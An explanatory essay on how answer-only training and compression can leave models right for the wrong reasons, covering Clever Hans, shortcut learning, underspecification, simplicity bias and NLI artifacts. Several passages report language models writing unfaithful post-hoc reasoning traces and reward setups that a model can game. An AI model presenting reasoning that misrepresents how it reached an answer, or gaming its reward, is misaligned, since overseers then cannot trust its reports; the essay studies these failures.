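# How compression and fine-tuning for answer accuracy can produce correct outputs without knowing why they are correct

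## What it means to be right without knowing why

A system can give correct answers for reasons unrelated to what makes them correct. Psychologists studied this problem in a horse called Clever Hans long before computer scientists found it in neural networks. Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, and tapped his hoof to answer questions about sums, calendar dates, the spelling of words and the notes in a chord. He also answered some strangers, even when von Osten was absent, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no trickery.

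The commission was right about the trickery. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; first published in German in 1907) describes tests that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst and two colleagues ran in October and November 1904. In some trials the questioner knew the answer, and in others nobody present did. Hans read numerals off cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each sum knowing the total, he got 29 of 31 right. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

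Hans watched the questioner's head. He started tapping when the questioner leaned forward slightly to see the hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up very slightly at the expected count. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20 times, and when he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the 14th, Hans tapped 14 times.

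On Pfungst's account, the training probably taught Hans to respond to von Osten's movements, though von Osten didn't intend it. He gave Hans bread or a carrot for each correct answer. The wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words changed from lesson to lesson, but von Osten always straightened up just before giving the reward. Hans could therefore earn the same rewards by watching for that movement as by counting. When von Osten jerked upward at the wrong moment, Hans's answer was off by one, which people mistook for a counting error.

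Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name Clever Hans. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses it for a model that relies on shortcuts in its training data instead of the relevant features. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but, unlike the intended feature, does not make it right. In an example from *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), an image classifier labelled a photograph "horse" partly because of a watermark in the bottom left corner.

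### Four questions

"Knowing why" can mean several things, and a system can know why in one sense but not another. The examples of the horse and the watermark concern the source of an answer, meaning whether the feature that drives the answer also makes it right. This question applies to any system that gives answers, including one that never explains them.

Many current language models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the trace, or chain of thought. A trace is sound if its steps are true and support the answer. It is faithful if it reports what led the model to the answer, even if the steps are bad. If a model picked option C because C is usually right on such tests, and wrote exactly that, its trace would be faithful but unsound. A model can justify its answer if it can give good reasons when someone asks afterwards. It generates these reasons as new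 text, with the answer already in its input, and can draw on knowledge that played no part in producing the answer.

Suppose a user asks a model whether the square root of 2 is rational. The question and its answer appear in many textbooks, so the wording alone may be enough to produce "irrational". The model then writes out the standard proof by contradiction. The proof is valid, so the trace is sound, and the model can probably defend each step. But if the wording produced the answer and the trace presents it as the outcome of the proof, the trace is unfaithful. A reader can't tell from the proof whether this happened, but can test for it by asking about the square root of 4 in the same words. A model that still answers "irrational" was responding to the phrasing.

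In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early they could predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They used three methods at successive points in each reasoning trace: they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations; they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately; and they asked a second language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from early in the trace, well before the text indicated the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy started near chance and rose as the reasoning progressed.

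The contrast between the recall questions and the hard ones was much sharper in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace, where zero means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones, and for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227.

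However, a probe that appears to detect a settled decision may instead be detecting the next word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, their probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. This does not refute the finding about recall questions. With a different model and probe, on questions from the MMLU benchmark, Han and colleagues found the final answer much easier to identify than the upcoming candidate, and the evidence from forced answers does not depend on probes.

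*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the last token before the reasoning trace began, then pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found. The final answer often flipped. So in instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests), the answer is largely fixed before any reasoning is written at least some of the time, though the reasoning that follows may still be good.

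How often right answers come with bad reasoning depends heavily on how easy they are to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared two tasks. On the competition problems of MATH-500, where an answer can be almost any number or expression, the language model that did the grading extremely rarely found an invalid solution behind a right answer. When the task was to judge which of two responses people prefer, where random guessing is right half the time, flawed critiques accompanied correct verdicts far more often, at rates of 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for the task.

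Researchers call a right answer with an unsound reasoning trace a false positive, and these occur in mathematics too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted one small model's false positives into six types. In one type, called miracle steps, the crucial result appears without a derivation that the human annotators could follow.

### Where training scores only the answer

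A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets these weights using a huge body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Formally, it lowers −log p(next token | text so far), summed over the text. Much of the text contains reasoning, which the model learns to reproduce, but the procedure does not check whether the reasoning is true or whether the model relies on it.

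Models can learn shortcuts even when they are trained without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that such models can correctly represent two items as similar, or one item as anomalous, for the wrong reasons. Systems later built on these models start from those representations.

Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. In the simplest version, the data are questions x with labels y, such as customer messages labeled with the department that should handle them, and the procedure lowers −log p(y | x). Only the label is a target, so two models that give it the same probability get the same score, however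 they computed it. Developers can also fine-tune on written solutions, where every token of the solution is a target. This trains the model to write steps that resemble the examples, but it doesn't check that the steps are true.

Reinforcement learning does away with the written target. The model produces a trace and an answer, a program computes a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. A verifiable reward is one that comes from an automatic check of the final answer. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about sound, gives a common form:

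R = 1[ŷ = y] + λ · 1[valid format]

The first term is 1 if the model's answer ŷ matches the reference answer y and 0 otherwise. The second adds a bonus of λ for correct formatting. *AudioRSI* points out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful analysis. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) raises the possibility that, under rewards of this kind, a trace can contradict its own final answer and still receive both terms. The procedure typically makes the whole response more likely, so it also reinforces wrong steps that happen to precede a right answer.

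This training does not need a reasoning trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) used one prompt with instructions to reason before answering and another with instructions to give only the answer. Checking the final answer works equally well with both.

Outcome supervision scores only the final answer during training. Process supervision scores the reasoning steps, either alone or together with the answer. In *Judge Before Answer*, a second language model rewards the reasoning trace for being coherent, being relevant and actually supporting the answer. One of the rewards in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) combines the two kinds of supervision, with a weight of 0.9 on the process and 0.1 on the outcome.

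Outcome supervision remains attractive because answer checkers are more reliable than model judges. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes answer checkers as exact but limited to tasks with a reference answer, and model judges as usable everywhere but overconfident and easy to game. A developer who switches from grading answers to grading reasoning steps therefore gets a measure that applies more broadly but is less reliable.

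Compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a finished model while keeping its accuracy. Engineers have three main methods. Pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little, quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller or faster model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the original, the teacher. When pruning or quantising, engineers usually try to change the network's signals or outputs as little as possible on a sample of text. None of these methods, in its ordinary form, tests why the original model was right. If a teacher relies on a shortcut, the student trains on outputs that fit the shortcut. Engineers commonly judge the compressed model by answer accuracy, the share of questions on which its final answer matches the reference answer, however it reached that answer.

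### What a test score leaves open

Developers measure answer accuracy on a test set, a collection of questions that they keep out of training. They usually create it by splitting one pool of data at random. The test then shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but not how it reaches its answers, because any shortcut that works on the training data also works on the test data.

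In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answer on new pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. The network did very well on them, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, because it had learned to classify by position.

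Hans had performed for thousands of spectators over many months, nearly always with a questioner who knew the answer and stood in plain view, so a larger test of the same kind would not have helped. A much smaller number of trials settled the matter by separating the right answer from the visible presence of someone who knew it. The same reasoning can be stated formally for statistical models.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. A network that goes by position works just as well for someone who only needs to sort pictures with the original layout. The difference between the rules matters to the user in three common situations.

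Under distribution shift, features that occurred together in training may not occur together in use. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, the model could predict reasonably well while knowing little about the disease. More generally, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns that such models do well on their own test sets but fail in the world, as when a model that identifies horses by a copyright sign in the image meets horses without one.

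Whether an explanation needs to be sound or faithful also depends on what the reader wants it for. An engineer who wants to use a derivation needs it to be sound, and a valid proof is equally useful whether the model found the answer through it or recalled the answer and wrote the proof afterwards. An auditor who reads traces to find out what drives a model's decisions needs them to be faithful, because a sound argument that played no part in the decision could badly mislead her. Asking the model to justify its answer gives her little help either, since a capable model can argue well for an answer it reached some other way.

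Finally, developers reuse traces as training data. They often have a strong model write many solutions, keep those with the right final answer, and fine-tune another model on them. This filter keeps every solution that reaches the right answer through unsound steps, so the second model learns to imitate errors that the first model's accuracy score didn't measure.

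## Why a score on answers leaves the reasons open

Supervised training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit a set of reference answers. Let the training set contain questions x₁ to xₙ with answers y₁ to yₙ, and let f_θ(x) be the output of a model with weights θ. The procedure looks for weights that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how badly one output fits its answer, and for labels it is usually −log p(y | x). The weights affect the loss only through the outputs f_θ(xᵢ), so two models that give the same outputs on the training questions have the same loss. The two models can also tie on a test set from the same pool, as in the stars-and-moons task.

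The search for a low loss can still favour one of the tied models. Gradient descent, the standard search method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on how strongly that weight affects the outputs. Some rules are closer to the starting weights than others, so the rule a model learns depends on the details of the search as well as the data.

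### Many models with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Some of these models may use the intended features, but a pipeline that selects models only by held-out performance cannot distinguish them from the others.

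Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with no neural network in it. The number of infected people I, in a population of N with S people still susceptible, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D. Take β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days, and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both give growth of 0.2 per day and the same early curve, yet the first pair implies a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second a peak below 5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started.

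They then looked for the same problem in neural networks by retraining them with a different random seed, which sets arbitrary details of a run such as the initial weights, and keeping everything else the same. Fifty copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Even on the ordinary images, two of these models with nearly equal accuracy gave different answers 16% of the time.

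D'Amour and colleagues came closer to measuring the reasons behind the answers in an experiment with the language model BERT. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did well, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and checked whether the difference between the two ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. It was only weakly related to the test score (rank correlation 0.21, with a confidence interval reaching down to zero), so a developer who picked the model with the highest score would have learned little about how much it relied on gender.

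Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves the test score. If a doctor's ink mark on a photograph reveals a diagnosis that the image alone does not, the best-scoring model has to use the mark, and every training run will have the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the intended features could score just as well. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to require better behaviour without giving up accuracy if they test for it separately.

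### A worked example with two features

A model with two weights is enough to show how training breaks a tie. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended feature equals y, and the shortcut equals 3y. Logistic regression computes a single number, the logit

z = w₁·(intended feature) + w₂·(shortcut)

and predicts +1 if z is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yz)). On the training data yz = w₁ + 3w₂, which we can call m, and the downhill direction of the loss is

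(change in w₁, change in w₂) ∝ 1/(1 + e^m) · (1, 3)

Every step therefore adds three times as much to w₂ as to w₁. If both weights start at zero, then after some training they equal a and 3a for some positive a. The logit is then a·y + 3a·3y = 10a·y, which is right on every example.

If the shortcut flips to −3y while the intended feature still equals y, the logit becomes a·y − 9a·y = −8a·y, and the model is wrong every time. A model with weights 10a and 0 would have had the same training logits, and so the same loss and perfect accuracy, but it would have stayed correct after the flip. Gradient descent starting from zero weights doesn't reach this second model because a unit of weight on the shortcut changes the logit three times as much as a unit on the intended feature.

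A general result for logistic regression explains why the starting point matters little here. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that if a straight boundary can separate the two classes, the weights keep growing but their direction converges to that of the boundary with the largest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as selecting one solution among infinitely many that have no training errors. In the two-feature example, the boundary that weights the features 1 to 3 has a margin of √10, or about 3.2, compared with 1 for the boundary that uses only the intended feature.

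Whether the model is right after the flip depends on the size of the shortcut. If the shortcut equals s·y, the weights become a and s·a, and after the flip the logit is a(1 − s²)·y. The model is wrong when s is above 1, undecided when s equals 1, and right when s is below 1. Scale here represents ease of learning. In a real network, the shortcut can be easier to learn without being a larger number, because small changes to the weights may be enough to make the output follow it, while the intended feature may require many weights to change together.

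The example also depends on the shortcut never failing in training. If we add one training example with label +1, an intended feature of 1 and a shortcut of −3, the largest-margin boundary uses only the intended feature. But Soudry and colleagues showed that the direction of the weights converges very slowly, continuing long after the training errors are gone, so a model that stops training earlier can still put considerable weight on the shortcut.

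### How easy features crowd out others

Networks with more than two weights often show a similar preference, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, and a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

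Researchers trained networks on artificial data in which every feature, simple or complex, was enough on its own to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they replaced a feature's value in each example with its value from another example, which broke its link to the label. In one test with a single simple feature and 249 complex ones, scrambling all the complex features made no difference to how well the network separated the classes, but scrambling the simple one reduced its performance to chance. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one.

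The result held for images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above each photograph, a zero for every car and a one for every truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs, but it did not use them when a digit was present.

In these experiments, preferring the simple feature did not lower the networks' accuracy on ordinary test data, but in another experiment it did. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and left several complex features that predicted all of them. Small fully connected networks still relied entirely on the noisy feature and scored about 95% on test data, though they fitted 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples. They evidently fitted most of the training examples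 that the simple feature could not explain without learning the rule that would have explained them. Adding exceptions, the remedy from the two-feature example, can therefore fail when a network has enough capacity to memorize them one by one.

*Gradient starvation* is a proposed mechanism. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. At the start of training, m is 0 and the factor 1/(1 + e^m) above is 0.5. When m reaches 5, with the shortcut supplying 4.5 of it, the factor has fallen to about 0.007. The model now gets its examples right with confidence, so they barely change the weight of the intended feature any further. That weight is 0.5, whereas a model without access to the shortcut would need a weight of 5 to be equally confident.

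*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces how much the fully trained network responds to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. In a small experiment, it also trains a two-layer network to classify points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change that. Replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs produced a boundary that used both coordinates. The paper notes that starvation can also help as long as the dominant feature remains reliable, because a network that ignores weak features is less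 likely to fit noise.

It is unclear how far this preference for easily learned features carries over to natural data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, and they try to supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues offer the wider claim only as a conjecture. The BERT results also show that the preference is not always decisive, because 100 training runs on the same task differed in how much they relied on gender. They would have relied on it about equally if the easiest feature always won outright. Plausibly, ease of learning determines which feature a network uses when one is much easier than the rest, and the seed has more influence when the features are about equally easy.

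### Learning as a kind of compression

Theorists also describe learning itself as compression, in a different sense from making a finished model cheaper to run. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code for a signal that preserves as much information as possible about something else, as a description of a face might preserve only what identifies the person. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, apply the idea to language models trained on final answers. They write the goal of training as minimising

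−I(Z;R) + β·I(X;Z)

where X is the question, Z is the model's internal representation of it and R is the reward. I(A;B) is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. The first term favours a representation that predicts the reward, and the second charges β for every bit it keeps about the question.

Chen and colleagues set R to 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this means that a model that is always right receives a constant reward, and nothing can carry information about a constant. They describe the objective as a conceptual surrogate rather than a loss used in training. The argument makes more sense if R stands for the correct answer.

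Suppose the answer is yes or no with equal probability, a shortcut reveals it, and a full derivation contains it along with 20 further bits of intermediate results. A representation that keeps only the shortcut's answer scores −1 + β, and one that keeps the whole derivation scores −1 + 21β, which is worse for any positive β because lower scores are better. But a model could also carry out the derivation and keep only its one-bit answer, which would score −1 + β as well. The objective therefore explains why training might discard the detail behind an answer, but any preference for the shortcut over the derivation has to come from how hard each is to learn.

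Researchers disagree about whether real networks compress in this way. One influential account predicted that training has two phases, with a network first fitting the labels and then discarding irrelevant information about its inputs. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports evidence that the second phase depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation inside each unit. Networks with tanh units appeared to compress, while networks with ReLU units did not. The review adds that the true mutual information is vacuous in a network whose output is a fixed function of its input, and that estimates of it made by sorting activations into bins are inaccurate.

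In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) found both phases in the pretraining of a language model, OLMo2 7B, using an estimator that is practical at that scale. Models below 7 billion parameters struggled to compress later in training. Across six families of models, those that kept less information about the input for each bit about the output tended to do better on benchmarks. Conklin and colleagues approximated each context by its last few tokens at most, and usually by only the last one. Their measure also counts every bit that helps predict the following text, whether it comes from a shortcut or an intended feature, so a model could compress well on this measure while relying on either.

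### What the shortcut screening theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues combine the bottleneck with simplicity bias to argue that outcome supervision steers language models towards shortcuts. They model a question as an intended feature C (the logic needed to derive the answer), a shortcut S (such as variable names or sentence length), and noise. Their shortcut screening theorem has two premises.

The screening premise is that R ⊥ C | S in the training data, which means that once the shortcut S is known, the intended feature C doesn't help predict the reward R. Outside the training data, the shortcut no longer predicts the reward.

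The ease premise is that shortcuts are much easier to learn. Chen and colleagues define a feature's difficulty as the smallest number of training examples needed to learn it to a given accuracy, and they assume this number is far lower for S than for C.

From these premises they conclude that outcome-based training admits a representation Z* that is approximately a function of S, earns nearly full reward, and satisfies I(Z*; C | S) = 0, meaning that it holds no information about the intended feature C beyond what the shortcut S gives. They argue that a function of S can predict the reward well enough, that training favours it over a function that also encodes C because it is easier to learn, and that it contains nothing about C beyond S.

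Much of this conclusion is already in the premises. The claim that a function of S suffices for the reward restates the screening premise, and a function of S adds nothing to S by definition. Only the claim that training favours the shortcut is about training, and there the proof relies on the ease premise without following the weights through gradient descent. Shah and colleagues did prove a result of that kind, but only for one small network on one artificial dataset.

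The two-feature example shows how little the screening premise contributes. Each feature completely determines the label, so the premise would still hold if the shortcut and the intended feature swapped roles, and only the difference in scale favours the shortcut. The theorem's conclusion also doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones in this example. The shortcut determines the intended feature, so I(Z; C | S) is zero for every possible model, including the one with weights 10a and 0, which ignores the shortcut.

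The premises may still describe some training sets well. Where they do, a further theorem in the paper gives a lower bound of (1 − η)·δ for the error on new data, where η is the share of cases in which the shortcut still agrees with the intended logic and δ is the smallest loss on the remaining cases. The bound follows quickly from the assumption that the model uses only S. It does not depend on the number of training examples, so more data of the same kind cannot help such a model. A million further examples of the form (y, 3y) would leave the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if the shortcut is hard to learn or the intended logic is simple.

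The researchers took 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, discarded 28 that were unsolvable, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the rest under a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. A response counted as right only if it followed the new rule. They tested three models, each under outcome supervision and under process supervision, and averaged the results over five runs.

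| Model | Supervision | Accuracy, standard rules | Accuracy, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The two versions of each model score within two percentage points of each other on standard problems, but 15 to 30 points apart under the changed rules. This is good evidence that answer accuracy on standard problems can miss a large difference between models. Some outcome-trained models restated the new rule in the trace and then calculated in the usual order.

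This experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem. Its "shortcut" is the ordinary order of operations, which is correct for the standard problems. A model that applies it too rigidly has failed to follow an instruction, but its earlier right answers may have come from sound reasoning. The experiment also doesn't report how the models performed before either kind of training, so outcome supervision may have caused the weakness or left it in place. The gap in accuracy between standard and changed rules was about 30 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 36 for the 7-billion-parameter one, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. But both models kept about 55% of their standard accuracy under the changed rules, so the wider gap mostly reflects the larger model's higher starting accuracy.

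They also trained probes on the models' internal activations, using problems in which a familiar symbol had a new meaning, such as "+" for multiplication. In the outcome-trained models, the probes could identify the symbol from the first layer but identified the operation it stood for at close to chance. In the process-trained models, the probes could identify the operation in the deeper layers. This fits the theory, though it comes from a single run per model.

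### When training on answers teaches the steps

But rewarding only the final answer can also lead a model to learn the real step-by-step procedure. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on one task.

The input lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains with n points each, and then names a starting point on one of them. The model has to name the last point of that chain. It can write other points first, and its answer is the first endpoint it writes. The reward is 1 if this is the right endpoint and 0 if it is the end of the other chain. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for all chain lengths without writing intermediate steps.

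A high reward doesn't determine which method the model uses. The model can follow the links directly from the starting point to the end, or wander back and forth along the correct chain any number of times before reaching the end, and the reward is the same. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training by policy gradient, which makes rewarded responses more likely, leads to the direct route if the training data contain enough easy examples.

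An example is easy if its starting point is close to the end of the chain. The theorem requires a fixed share c of the training examples to start within some constant distance of the end, however long the chains are. It also requires all the other examples to be hard, but the researchers think only the proof needs this condition. Training for a time proportional to n²/(c·ε²) then makes every step a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for all starting points, including ones farther from the end than any in training. If instead every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

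An untrained model often jumps to a distant point or to the other chain, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it has a 10% chance of jumping at each step. From 50 steps away, it avoids jumping only about 0.5% of the time, so it is right about half the time, and becoming slightly more likely to step forward barely changes its reward. From two steps away, it avoids jumping 81% of the time, so the same improvement raises the reward noticeably. The model learns from easy examples to step forward, and can use the same rule on hard ones.

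The proof makes strong assumptions. It covers a one-layer transformer with no nonlinearity in its attention, and training changes only one part of the model. The model must start out slightly more likely to step forward than backward, as if from pretraining, so the reward amplifies a procedure that is already weakly present. In further experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed several of the technical assumptions and found the same behaviour.

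They also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, using systems of arithmetic equations in which variables depend on one another. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. When the model trained only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mix from 1 to 10 gave 91.6% even though it contained no problems as hard as those in the test. Training only on very easy problems was not enough. On a version in which the variables formed a single chain, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the efficient method, which traces the chain back from the target variable and then computes values forward. This is evidence that the written reasoning was sound, but it depends on the judge and covers only what the model wrote.

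These findings are consistent with the shortcut screening theorem because the chain task violates its screening premise. Ran-Milo and colleagues assign points to the chains at random, so no surface feature of the input reveals which endpoint is correct. If the correct endpoint always had the lower number, a model could earn the full reward by comparing the two endpoints' numbers, without following the links. Their theorem would then not establish which method training would find, and both methods would get full marks on a test set with the same numbering.

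## Fine-tuned models that are right because of spurious features

Ordinary datasets also contain unintended shortcuts. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers found that fine-tuned models had used them to score highly in tasks as different as judging arguments and reading chest X-rays. The researchers identified features that correlated with the label, tested models on cases where the correlation no longer held, and measured how far performance fell.

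### Labels that one sentence gives away

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a system that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time.

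In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It chose the correct label 67.0% of the time on SNLI and 52% to 54% of the time on MultiNLI, a more varied dataset where always guessing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to word them differently for each label. They often made a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody" or "no", an entailed sentence by swapping a specific word for a general one ("animal" for "dog"), and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a reason. Neutral sentences also tended to be longer.

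Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets. Without the premise, the network did clearly better on six of them than always guessing the most common label would, and it scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, higher than the 80.6% of the best published system, which read both sentences. On the other four it did no better than guessing the most common label, so the problem is widespread but not inherent in the task.

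These results show that the cues exist, but a model that reads both sentences might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into an Easy set, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and a Hard set, which it had answered incorrectly. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy set and 72.7% on the Hard set. A model that always gave the same answers as that classifier would have scored zero on the Hard set, so this model must have used the premise much of the time. The 21-point gap suggests that it also relied on the cues, though the Hard questions may be harder for other reasons.

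Deleting the easy examples from the training data may not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a cue for those labels instead.

### A rule that fails when the words are rearranged

Some shortcuts involve both sentences, so hiding the premise can't reveal them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong answer when it is "The actor was paid by the judge".

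In the MultiNLI training data, the word-overlap rule gives the right label for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for 261, so it is right in 89% of the cases it covers. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can learn a separate negation rule for those and keep the word-overlap rule for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, to check whether models follow the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. In all 30,000 sentence pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of them. The set covers three versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is any rearrangement of the premise's words, any unbroken run of them, or any complete clause or phrase. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where it scored 84% on the ordinary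 test. On HANS, it was right 95% to 99% of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis, depending on the version, and 4% to 16% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT was never right when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

BERT's average accuracy over all of HANS is about 55%, which is close to chance. Only splitting the results by correct answer shows that BERT was following a rule. The split also helps rule out the explanation that the sentences were just difficult. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, and their accuracy was similar on entailed pairs (75%) and the rest (77%).

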